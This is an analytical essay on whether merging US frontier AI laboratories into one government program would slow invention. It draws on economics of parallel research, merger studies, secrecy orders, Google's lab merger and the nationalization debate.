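The starting date matters more. If the program had begun in 2024, only one of four first sources would have been inside it, but outsiders already had the papers they needed, so the program could have read about the other three. If a secret program had begun in 2017, six of the seven methods from outside the companies would have been in doubt, because their inventors relied on something Google or OpenAI released after that date. The exception is Baidu's work on power laws. A program that began in 2020 falls in between. By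 then the transformer, GPT-2 and the first RLHF papers were public, but the players who discovered step-by-step prompting still needed access to GPT-3. DeepSeek would have had Google's 2017 mixture-of-experts layer to build on, but not the transformer version.

A program that published as freely as Google did in 2017 would have avoided most of this damage.

The totals depend on which methods go into the table. Instruction tuning, for example, is missing because several groups have a claim to it. The entries marked "none" are weaker evidence than they look. As Clancy points out, people who could rediscover an idea usually hear about it first and stop looking. A company may also have found the same idea and kept it secret.

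### Would someone else have found the same things?

In 1922, William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas of Columbia University listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently at about the same time. In two of their examples, quoted by Kelly (2010), five men each claimed to be the sole inventor of the steamboat, and at least six claimed the electric railway. According to AcaWiki's *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, Ogburn and Thomas concluded that an invention is inevitable once its preconditions are in place and doesn't depend on any one inventor.

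Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, argues that almost all important technologies were invented independently by more than one person or team at about the same time. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed for patents on the telephone on the same day. Inventors respond to the same demand and start from the same earlier work. Lemley also cites the historian Joel Mokyr, who holds that inventions are rarer when a few people guard knowledge closely. If so, a secret program would make rediscovery less likely.

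Clear cases of independent discovery in AI research include learning from preferences in 2011, expert iteration in 2017 and instruction tuning in 2021. Each time, separate groups had chosen to work on the same problem, which a program that tried to avoid duplication would have discouraged.

Lemley's critics doubt that his cases are as similar as he says. John Howells and Ron Katznelson say in IPWatchdog's *A Critique of Mark Lemley’s “The Myth of the Sole Inventor”* (2011) that he has the facts wrong about Edison, the Wright brothers, Watt and others. Lemley defended his account in *Lemley Responds* (2011). A blog post on patents, *Do simultanous inventors benefit society equally?* (2016), objects that "simultaneous" inventors did not have the same invention, so one can't simply replace another.

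This objection applies well to scaling laws. Of the three groups that published power laws for language models, only OpenAI gave a rule for dividing a compute budget. A program with only Baidu's curves would still have had to work out how large a model to train.

Lists of simultaneous discoveries have another weakness, which the sociologist Robert Merton recognised even though he defended the theory. Historians know who solved a problem but usually not how many others tried and failed (Merton, 1963, *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*). No one therefore knows how many researchers it takes to make a discovery likely. Merton warned that if funders give only one or very few grants for work on a problem to avoid "wasteful duplication", its solution may become "anything but inevitable".

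A simple model of chance shows how simultaneous discovery and failure can both be common. Suppose that an average of m teams solve each problem in a given period, and that they succeed independently of one another. The Poisson formula then gives the probability that exactly k teams solve a particular problem:

P(k) = mᵏ × e^(−m) / k!

where k! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to k, and 0! is 1. With invented averages of 1 and 0.5, the results are:

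| Average number of successful teams | No team | One team | Two or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 37% | 26% |
| 0.5 | 61% | 30% | 9% |

In the first case, a quarter of the problems have more than one discoverer, yet more than a third have none. A historian would see only the solved problems, and about 40% of those would be simultaneous discoveries. If a merger halved the number of independent attempts, the share of unsolved problems would rise to 61%. A program could avoid this by letting several teams work on the same problem in their own ways.

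The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton compared this formula with the lists collected by Merton and by Ogburn and Thomas, and found that it predicts almost all the variation in how many people made each discovery. He concludes in *Select Publication Abstracts* that many possible discoveries are never made, and that luck matters so much that neither genius nor historical circumstances alone can explain scientific progress.

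In *Is Science Inevitable?* (2025), Li, Lin and Wu reject the Poisson formula but agree with Merton that breakthroughs tend to come in multiples. In their data, most problems have few co-discoverers, but a few have many. Their standard for a match is loose, since they treat two papers as versions of the same breakthrough if both displace the same earlier paper in later citations. *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (2025) classifies 64 of 80 papers as simultaneous discoveries, but in 30 of those cases the same authors had spread their findings over several papers.

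Clancy looks at whole fields instead of famous cases, and estimates that other researchers independently duplicate only about 2 to 3% of papers. If an idea has that chance of occurring to someone else each year, there is a 54 to 67% chance that no one else will publish it within 20 years. If the yearly chance is 10%, the chance that no one will publish it falls to 12%. Important problems attract more people. In structural biology, the most popular group of related proteins drew almost 50 times as many submissions as the typical group. Clancy concludes that the ideas most at risk of being missed are those whose importance becomes clear only afterwards.

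The transformer was fairly unlikely to be missed. Translation was an obvious goal, recurrent networks were an obvious bottleneck, and several groups were already using self-attention, so someone else would probably have built something similar within a few years. A single program was most likely to miss ideas that looked much less important at the time, such as teaching a simulated robot to do backflips from human comparisons in 2017, or enlarging a text predictor in 2018 when BERT was outperforming it.

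### How much would a missed idea cost?

Missing an idea slows a program down only if it can't compensate in some other way. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at 2017 budgets, switching from recurrent networks to the transformer was worth about 77 times as much compute. They also cite an estimate that the compute used for notable models grew 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, a program without the transformer would have needed about three years of growth to make up for it. The same calculation gives much shorter delays for other methods:

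| Missed method | Compute needed to compensate | Equivalent growth in budgets |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 77× | 3.1 years |
| Corrected scaling rule | 3.7× | 11 months |
| Muon | 2× | 6 months |
| Rotary position encoding | 1.44× | 3 months |

Pooling compute could make up for missing the smaller innovations. If four equally large companies put all their compute into one training run, they would have four times as much as each had alone. Muon and rotary encoding together would reduce the compute needed by a factor of at most 2.9, so the pooled compute would more than make up for missing both. It would fall far short of making up for missing the transformer. A single program could therefore have missed many small improvements without falling behind, but missing one large one could have delayed it by years.

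These figures cover only pretraining. Human feedback and reinforcement learning for reasoning gave models abilities that developers had not achieved by adding pretraining compute, so a program that missed either method might have had no practical way to compensate.

### Does Google's record support a single program?

Google is the best example of how inventive one organization can be, since it had a large part in most of the six methods. A government program with as much money might be as inventive.

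But other companies often did more with Google's ideas than Google did. OpenAI combined Google's pretraining and transformer in GPT, and released ChatGPT after Google had chosen not to push a chatbot of its own. OpenAI was also the first to show how much large-scale reinforcement learning could improve reasoning, although Google had helped develop STaR two years earlier. Other companies also missed opportunities in their own work. Baidu had scaling curves but didn't build a large language model at the time, and it was OpenAI's customers who discovered step-by-step prompting in OpenAI's model.

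Chemistry has a similar example in the periodic table, which had at least six discoverers over seven years in the 1860s, according to *The discovery of the periodic table as a case of simultaneous discovery* (Scerri, 2015). The first, the French geologist Émile Béguyer de Chancourtois, seems to have lost interest after his publisher left out the diagrams. When John Newlands presented his version to the London Chemical Society, a listener asked whether he had tried putting the elements in alphabetical order, and the society declined to publish his paper. William Odling, a prominent chemist, didn't develop his own table further. Chemists eventually gave most of the credit to Dmitri Mendeleev, who published his in 1869. Merton argues that repeated discoveries are useful because they give an idea that went unnoticed the first time another chance.

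Google's parent company was also less unified than a single program would be. The transformer and the scaling correction both came before Google Brain and DeepMind merged, and DeepMind made the correction by testing a rule that a competitor had published. A government program could copy part of this arrangement by keeping several independent teams and letting them publish. Replacing OpenAI would be harder, because OpenAI didn't need Google's permission to pursue an idea Google had neglected.

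## Does pooling research in one program reduce the ideas that get tried?

Pooling research doesn't have to reduce the variety of ideas tried. One director can pay for several approaches at once, as the Manhattan Project did, and rival companies often choose similar approaches. But drug companies that merged patented far less afterwards, and secrecy orders during the Second World War slowed later invention. A program keeps its variety only if some teams can keep working on ideas that its managers doubt. Google gave two laboratories that freedom for nine years before merging them.

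### The value of several attempts

In the 1950s, the US Air Force often had to choose an aircraft design before anyone knew which would work. Richard Nelson studied this problem at RAND, a research organization that advised the Air Force. In *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (1959), he recommended running several projects side by side in the early, cheap stages of development. This made most sense when the Air Force wanted a large advance, nobody knew which design was best, and a prototype cost little compared with the finished system.

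Nelson published a further analysis in 1961, and Scherer (2011), in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, works through its main example. A prototype fighter costs $10 million and takes 20 months. There is a 40% chance that tests show the design to be a good one, which needs another $50 million and 20 months. Otherwise it needs another $100 million and 50 months. If the Air Force builds several prototypes, it develops a good one whenever there is one:

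| Prototypes | Chance of a good design | Expected cost | Expected time | Cost if each month also costs $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | $90.0 million | 58.0 months | $148.0 million |
| 2 | 64% | $88.0 million | 50.8 months | $138.8 million |
| 3 | 78% | $90.8 million | 46.5 months | $137.3 million |
| 4 | 87% | $96.5 million | 43.9 months | $140.4 million |

The second prototype is worth more than it costs, and the third is worth buying if a month's delay costs $1 million. Nelson concluded that "we should be wary in damning the wastefulness of independent and competitive efforts".

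Scherer, an economist at Harvard, points out that Nelson left out a cheaper option. The Air Force could build and test one prototype, then start another only if the first was poor. With a limit of three prototypes, the expected cost falls to $80.4 million but the expected time rises to 65.7 months. On these figures, building one at a time is better if a month's delay costs less than about half a million dollars. The case for running approaches side by side is therefore stronger when a program is urgent.

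A program needs to try more approaches when each one is less likely to work. In another of Scherer's examples, each project has a 5% chance of success and the sponsor wants a 95% chance that at least one succeeds. That takes about 60 projects, nearly all of which will fail.

These calculations assume that one project's failure says nothing about the others. Four independent approaches with a 30% chance each will produce at least one success 76% of the time, since 1 − 0.7⁴ is 0.76. If all four share a flaw that decides whether they work, they succeed or fail together, and the chance is only 30%. Most real cases lie in between. Suppose all the approaches rest on one assumption, which is right with probability s, and each has an overall chance p of working. For n approaches, the chance of at least one success is

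s × (1 − (1 − p/s)ⁿ)

With four approaches at 30% each, this gives:

| Chance that the shared assumption is right | Chance that each approach then works | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 30% | 76% |
| 75% | 40% | 65% |
| 50% | 60% | 49% |
| 30% | 100% | 30% |

In the third row, even a hundred approaches could not raise the chance above 50%, while two fully independent approaches would give 51%. A program that measures its variety by counting projects may therefore greatly overestimate it.

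### Do rivals choose different approaches?

Competition doesn't guarantee independence either. In Dasgupta and Maskin's model in *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios* (1987), two competing laboratories choose projects that are more similar than would be best for society.

Competing laboratories can end up using the same method because the winner takes most of the reward. Suppose two laboratories can use a standard method with a 30% chance of success, and that if both use it they succeed or fail together. Either could switch to an unusual method with an independent 15% chance. If one switches, the chance that somebody solves the problem rises from 30% to 40.5%. But if tied laboratories are equally likely to get the prize, the one that switches lowers its own chance of winning from 15% to 12.8% and raises its rival's, so it keeps to the standard method. A director who cared only about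 solving the problem would assign one laboratory to each method.

This is a real argument for a single program, and frontier AI seems to fit it because nearly all the leading companies train transformers on text and then use reinforcement learning. But the director has to recognise which methods are truly different and keep funding one that looks half as likely to work. Dasgupta and Maskin themselves expect several projects to be better than one, unless the advantages of scale outweigh those of diversification.

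Other models are less favourable to pooling. In the model in *The road not taken* (Letina, 2013), a merger reduces both duplication and the variety of projects, while stronger competition increases variety. *Competition, Mergers, and R&D Diversity* finds that mergers often, though not always, reduce the number of projects an industry tries, and that the effect shrinks quickly when there are many rivals. A merger can even increase research if discoveries are useful to many others.

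The number of organizations left after pooling matters a great deal. In *Merger Effects on Innovation*, Haucap (2017) finds no general rule for how mergers affect innovation, but concludes that going from three companies to two is usually worse for it than going from five to four. These results are not reassuring about a program that absorbed every American laboratory, because it would leave only one.

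### What the Manhattan Project tried

The Manhattan Project is the best-known example of one program that tried several approaches at once. According to Scherer, US authorities initially backed five ways of producing material for an atomic bomb, and in May 1942 they expected each to cost about $100 million. They took four of the five methods into production. They also developed two bomb designs, one using uranium and the other plutonium, and dropped one bomb of each design on Japan.

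The officials in charge could not have picked the right method at the start. Their ranking of the five methods changed several times between 1940 and 1943. In December 1941, spinning uranium gas in centrifuges looked like one of the two best, but the engineering proved too difficult, and the project cancelled the centrifuge production plant in November 1942. The material for the uranium bomb came from two other methods, gaseous diffusion and electromagnetic separation, used together.

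The project therefore tried a variety of methods despite its secrecy and central control. It had plenty of money and little time, which is when Nelson's argument is strongest. It also had a clear test, which was whether a plant produced enough material. Most importantly, physicists could list the candidate methods in 1942, so the director's job was to fund them.

Funding several approaches in parallel protects a program against choosing the wrong one, but it does little for ideas that nobody thought to list. In 2017, nobody could have listed all the approaches that would matter for language models. A sensible list might have included larger recurrent networks and better attention, but hardly a game whose players would discover step-by-step prompting. Unlisted ideas come mostly from people who can start something without asking the program's director.

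### What happened when drug companies merged

Economists have studied drug industry mergers closely because drug companies patent most of their discoveries. *How mergers affect innovation* (Haucap, Rasch and Stiebale, 2019) compared merging European companies and their competitors with similar companies unaffected by mergers. An earlier version of the study covered 65 mergers.

*Non-price Effects of Mergers and Acquisitions*, a review by Haucap and Stiebale (2023), reports that patenting fell by more than 40% at merged companies and by 25% at their rivals in the four years after a merger. The decline was concentrated in technologies that both partners had worked on before. This suggests that merging frontier laboratories could reduce the number of ideas tried, because they work on nearly the same problems.

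The 40% figure is not a forecast for AI, for two reasons. Fewer patents don't always mean fewer ideas, because some of the lost patents would have covered duplicate work. A drug company may also buy a rival's project to stop it from competing with its own product, a motive that a public program lacks. *Killer Acquisitions* (Cunningham, Ederer and Ma, 2021) estimates that 5.3 to 7.4% of the acquisitions in its sample were of this kind.

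A different cause of decline would apply to a public program. Ornaghi and Cassi (2026), in *Do Pharmaceutical Acquisitions Undermine Innovation by Disrupting Human Capital*, followed thousands of inventors through more than 500 acquisitions between 1988 and 2015. They found losses even where no one had set out to stop a project:

- Inventors were 7 to 17 percentage points more likely to stop patenting altogether. The most productive ones, who normally stay active longest, lost most of that advantage.
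- Those who moved to another company produced about 30% fewer patents over the next three years than they otherwise would have.
- Those who stayed produced about 11% fewer.

Inventors who worked with colleagues from the acquiring company suffered only small, temporary losses, but they had been more productive to begin with. Ornaghi and Cassi suggest that mergers break up teams and unsettle careers. They can't tell whether an inventor who stopped patenting had retired, changed jobs or left the industry.

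Evidence from outside the drug industry is more mixed. Haucap and Stiebale describe a study of hard disk manufacturers in which some measures of innovation rose after the industry shrank from five companies to three. Another study of the same industry found that companies' incentive to innovate rises steeply with the number of competitors when there are few, then levels off. But most studies of mergers between competitors in Haucap and Stiebale's review find large negative effects on research and its results.

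### Access and secrecy

Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone monopoly, produced the transistor in 1947, which shows that one dominant organization can be very inventive. But other organizations were close behind. Dasgupta and Maskin quote an estimate that about 25 of them could have made a transistor once they knew it was possible.

In 1956 Bell settled an antitrust case by agreeing to license all its existing patents for free. Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2017), in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, found that this increased later inventions building on Bell's patents by 17%, mainly because young and small companies used them more. In the version published in 2020, they compared Bell's patents with closely matched patents from other companies and found a lasting increase, but only outside telecommunications. Bell still dominated the telephone business,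 so newcomers had little to gain there.

A single AI program could run into the same limit even if it published everything. If it also controlled most of the advanced chips, outsiders could build on its papers only through experiments that needed little compute. That would still leave them many ideas to try, since many of the innovations on Barnett's list needed little compute.

Secrecy has the opposite effect from licensing. During the Second World War, the US patent office issued secrecy orders on about 11,000 applications, in fields such as radar and synthetic materials. The orders barred inventors from disclosing their inventions, and the government lifted nearly all of them when the war ended. In *The Consequences of Invention Secrecy* (2019), the economist Daniel Gross found that the orders reduced and delayed later inventions in the same areas and kept some products off the market.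 The orders also seem to have kept the technology out of public view, as the government intended.

Gross's result is probably the closest match to a secret AI program, since it concerns government secrecy in fields with military uses. But the wartime orders lasted only a few years, and secrecy in an AI program could last much longer because a race with China has no obvious end.

### What happened at Google

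Google merged Google Brain and DeepMind in April 2023, less than five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The merger is the closest thing to a test of this question within AI. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that a single team with Google's computing resources would make faster progress.

The methods published since then fit the pessimistic view. Nine of the 14 methods in the thought experiment above appeared before the merger, and Google or DeepMind was a first source of five of those nine. Neither was the first known source of any of the five methods that appeared after the merger.

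This is weak evidence because five methods is a very small sample and DeepSeek had become a strong new source of ideas. Google DeepMind also reportedly became stricter about publishing, so its researchers may have invented as much as before but published less of it. Google has also remained one of the leading developers, which is what the merger was meant to achieve.

The timing is more informative than the count. Google kept two independent laboratories while it was comfortably ahead and combined them after a competitor publicly overtook it. A government that started a program to win a race would face that kind of competitive pressure from the start.

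### The best case for pooling

Pooling has three advantages that could outweigh some loss of variety. The most obvious is a larger training run, since four equal companies that combined their chips would have four times the compute of any one of them. Mertens and colleagues' estimate that compute explains most of the performance at the frontier suggests that this would help a lot, though the estimate is doubtful.

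However, the larger run is a one-time gain, while the loss from slower invention grows each year. Suppose that new ideas cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of three each year when the companies are separate. If pooling lowers that factor to 2.5, the program stays ahead for about seven and a half years, and if it lowers the factor to two, the lead lasts less than three and a half. These rates are hypothetical, but they show why pooling might appeal more to someone who expects a short race.

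Pooling would also allow tests that need more compute than any single company can spare, which matters more now that new methods take more compute to develop. Some ideas may go untested because each company needs its chips for its own version of the same product.

The third advantage is that researchers could share what their companies now keep secret. Suppose each of four companies has three methods that the others lack, and each method cuts the compute needed by a factor of 1.2, the size that Dario Amodei describes as most common. One company's three methods together cut compute by a factor of 1.7, and all twelve would cut it by a factor of 8.9. Each company would therefore gain about fivefold from sharing methods, more than from the extra chips. The true figure would be lower, because companies often find the same methods and because savings overlap, as Gundlach's tests of transformer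 improvements showed.

This last argument is the strongest because it compares a single program with the companies as they are today. A merger in 2026 would replace laboratories that hide their best work from one another, whereas in 2017 laboratories read each other's papers. But governments could get much of the same benefit without a merger by encouraging companies to publish.

### The current debate

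In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that matches people at most intellectual work. Gibbons (2026) quotes this request in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*. She also quotes the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, who called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025.

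Heads of technology companies take the possibility of nationalizing AI laboratories seriously. Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI* reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI has long thought it might be better if building AGI were a government project. Futurism, however, quotes him as saying nationalization doesn't seem very likely on the current path. Fortune (2026) reports that Alex Karp, who runs the defence contractor Palantir, warned in June 2026 that supporters of nationalization had the momentum.

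Supporters of a single program mostly argue from power and safety, not from invention. In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, the journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026) calls for the government to take over the AI companies without paying their owners. He treats AI as a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of a few unaccountable rich men, and sees the issue as one of sovereignty. He proposes using the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private industry for national defence. If he is right about the danger, slower invention might be acceptable, or even a benefit.

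Schneier and Sanders (2026) propose a more limited plan in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*. If OpenAI and Anthropic fail financially, the government would turn their research into public laboratories and run their data centres like electricity or water utilities. They say that replacing "perpetually dueling training runs" with cooperation would save money and energy. Financial failure looks unlikely for Anthropic, whose initial public offering in November 2026 was the largest in history (Associated Press, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*).

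Schneier and Sanders would also set researchers' pay at civil service levels and let those who object leave for any remaining private laboratories. The drug mergers suggest that many of the best researchers would leave. If the program had absorbed every American laboratory, they would have to move abroad to stay in the field.

On the other side, Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, argued in June 2026 that societies find out which ideas work through competition. Under nationalization, officials would have to choose which technical solutions to develop, and he expects bureaucracies to protect what already exists. One of his examples is the US board that once controlled airline routes and fares, whose own chairman helped abolish it because it consistently protected the airlines.

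The airline example concerns companies selling an established service, so it is better evidence about prices than about research. Thierer also attributes the internet to freedom from central control, but it grew out of a network funded by the US Defense Department. Public money and scattered researchers worked well together in that case.

The economic historian Carl Benedikt Frey makes a more precise version of Thierer's argument. In *How the Battle for Control Could Crush AI's Promise* (2025), he argues that central control suits countries that are catching up, because planners can see what to copy, while scattered experiments suit countries at the frontier. The Soviet Union had plenty of good scientists and built Zelenograd, outside Moscow, to rival Silicon Valley, but officials in Moscow directed the scientists' work. Japan led the world in refining cars and televisions, then fell behind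 in software.

Frey's distinction fits much of the history of language models, but these countries differed in many ways besides central control, and the Soviet Union was at the frontier in rocketry. His statement that large language models scored only about 5% on the ARC reasoning test is also out of date. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% on a harder successor to the test, according to ARC Prize results that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. This doesn't refute Frey's view that progress needs new methods as well as scale, because reinforcement learning for reasoning was introduced between the two results.

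Gibbons thinks the comparison with nuclear weapons is useful as a warning about leaving enormous decisions to one person, whether a president or the head of an AI company. But she thinks it can mislead because, unlike nuclear weapons, AI models are released to the public, and anyone may use them for harm. A secret program like the one that built the atomic bomb would settle who builds the technology but not how millions of people use it.

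In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), the research group Forethought expects pooled compute to speed up American work, and bureaucracy and reduced innovation to slow it down. It doesn't know which effect is larger. China might also respond by pooling its own research. Forethought's best guess is that a single project would do more harm than good, though mainly because it would concentrate power, and it stresses how uncertain this is.

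Much of this debate treats who owns the laboratories and how many there are as one question. A government could own several laboratories and let them compete. It could also hold shares in private companies, such as the 50% stake Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed, without merging any research. Only a merger would directly reduce the number of places where someone can decide to try an idea.

### Keeping variety inside one program

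A single program could fund rival teams. Forethought expects some racing between teams even inside a single project, and the Air Force has long paid competing companies to build prototypes. According to Scherer, two full-scale prototypes competed in the 1990s before the military chose the designs that became the F-22 and F-35. For AI, each team would need its own chips, a budget for several years and the right to continue after losing an early comparison, as GPT did to BERT.

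Teams in one program can also learn from each other's failures, which separate companies hide. But sharing more also makes their thinking more alike. One compromise would be for teams to share results but make their own plans.

Rivalry between teams inside one program is easy to cancel because it depends only on a promise. When money is short or a deadline is near, a second team looks like waste. Forethought makes a similar point about checks on a single project's power, which would depend on policy, whereas separate companies compete because they have to survive.

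Open publication would do more to increase the variety of ideas tried, because it reaches people whom no planner has thought of. But it conflicts with the commission's aim of beating China, since Chinese researchers would read the papers too. A program could publish general methods and keep its data, code and trained models secret, although it would often have to decide which methods were too valuable to release. Google DeepMind, for example, has reportedly delayed strategic papers by six months.

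Grants to universities and small companies would leave some decisions outside the program. Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, prefer the Apollo moon program as a model because it was public and civilian and involved much of society. They want the government to pay for alternatives to the transformer, since private money goes overwhelmingly to transformers. Dasgupta and Maskin's model supports such funding because it would go to the unusual methods that competing companies neglect. The government could provide it without taking over anyone's laboratory.

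### When AI does the research

AI models now do a growing share of AI research, which could make a single program much more varied. An agent (a model that works through a long task by itself) costs far less than a researcher and has no career to protect. A director who would never pay 60 teams to try ideas that each have a 5% chance of success might let 60 agents try them. By Nelson's reasoning, a program should try more prototypes when each one costs less.

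But a thousand copies of one model are not a thousand independent researchers. Suppose there is a 50% chance that an idea lies in a model's blind spot, so that no copy will ever propose it. If it doesn't, each copy has a 1% chance of finding it. A program then divides 1,000 agents among different numbers of models, with blind spots that are independent of one another:

| Models | Agents per model | Chance that at least one agent finds the idea |
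|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 50% |
| 2 | 500 | 75% |
| 4 | 250 | 91% |

Adding more copies of the first model would not raise the 50%. A single program would be tempted to use its best model for everything, while separate companies mostly use their own. But the companies' models aren't fully independent, because they learn from much of the same text and sometimes from each other's outputs, so having several companies helps less than the table suggests.

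*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Epoch AI, November 2026) gives some idea of how serious the problem is. Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard it expects of its staff on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged about 82% of that standard and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt, and they had trouble telling which findings mattered.

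The models also rated their own output above better work by people. If a program let a model choose which experiments to run, this preference could do more damage than a lack of ideas, because the model might reject an unusual proposal from a person or a different model before anyone tested it.

Epoch AI's tasks came from one organization, and the test didn't measure whether different models make the same mistakes. Models may also be more inventive where a program can check the result. In mathematics they have solved problems that had been open for decades, and a proof checker can find the one correct proof among a thousand attempts. Much of AI research can be checked only partly in this way. A training run gives a clear score, but the idea with the better early score can turn out to be the worse one, as the history of BERT and GPT shows.

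The supply of chips would limit such a program in any case. Agents can propose experiments much faster than computers can run them, so someone has to decide which ones get the compute. If one office or model makes that decision, a program could have a million agents and still try only the ideas that office or model rates as plausible. Dividing the compute among several teams, with different models and separate authority over how to use it, would preserve the variety of ideas tried better than adding agents would.
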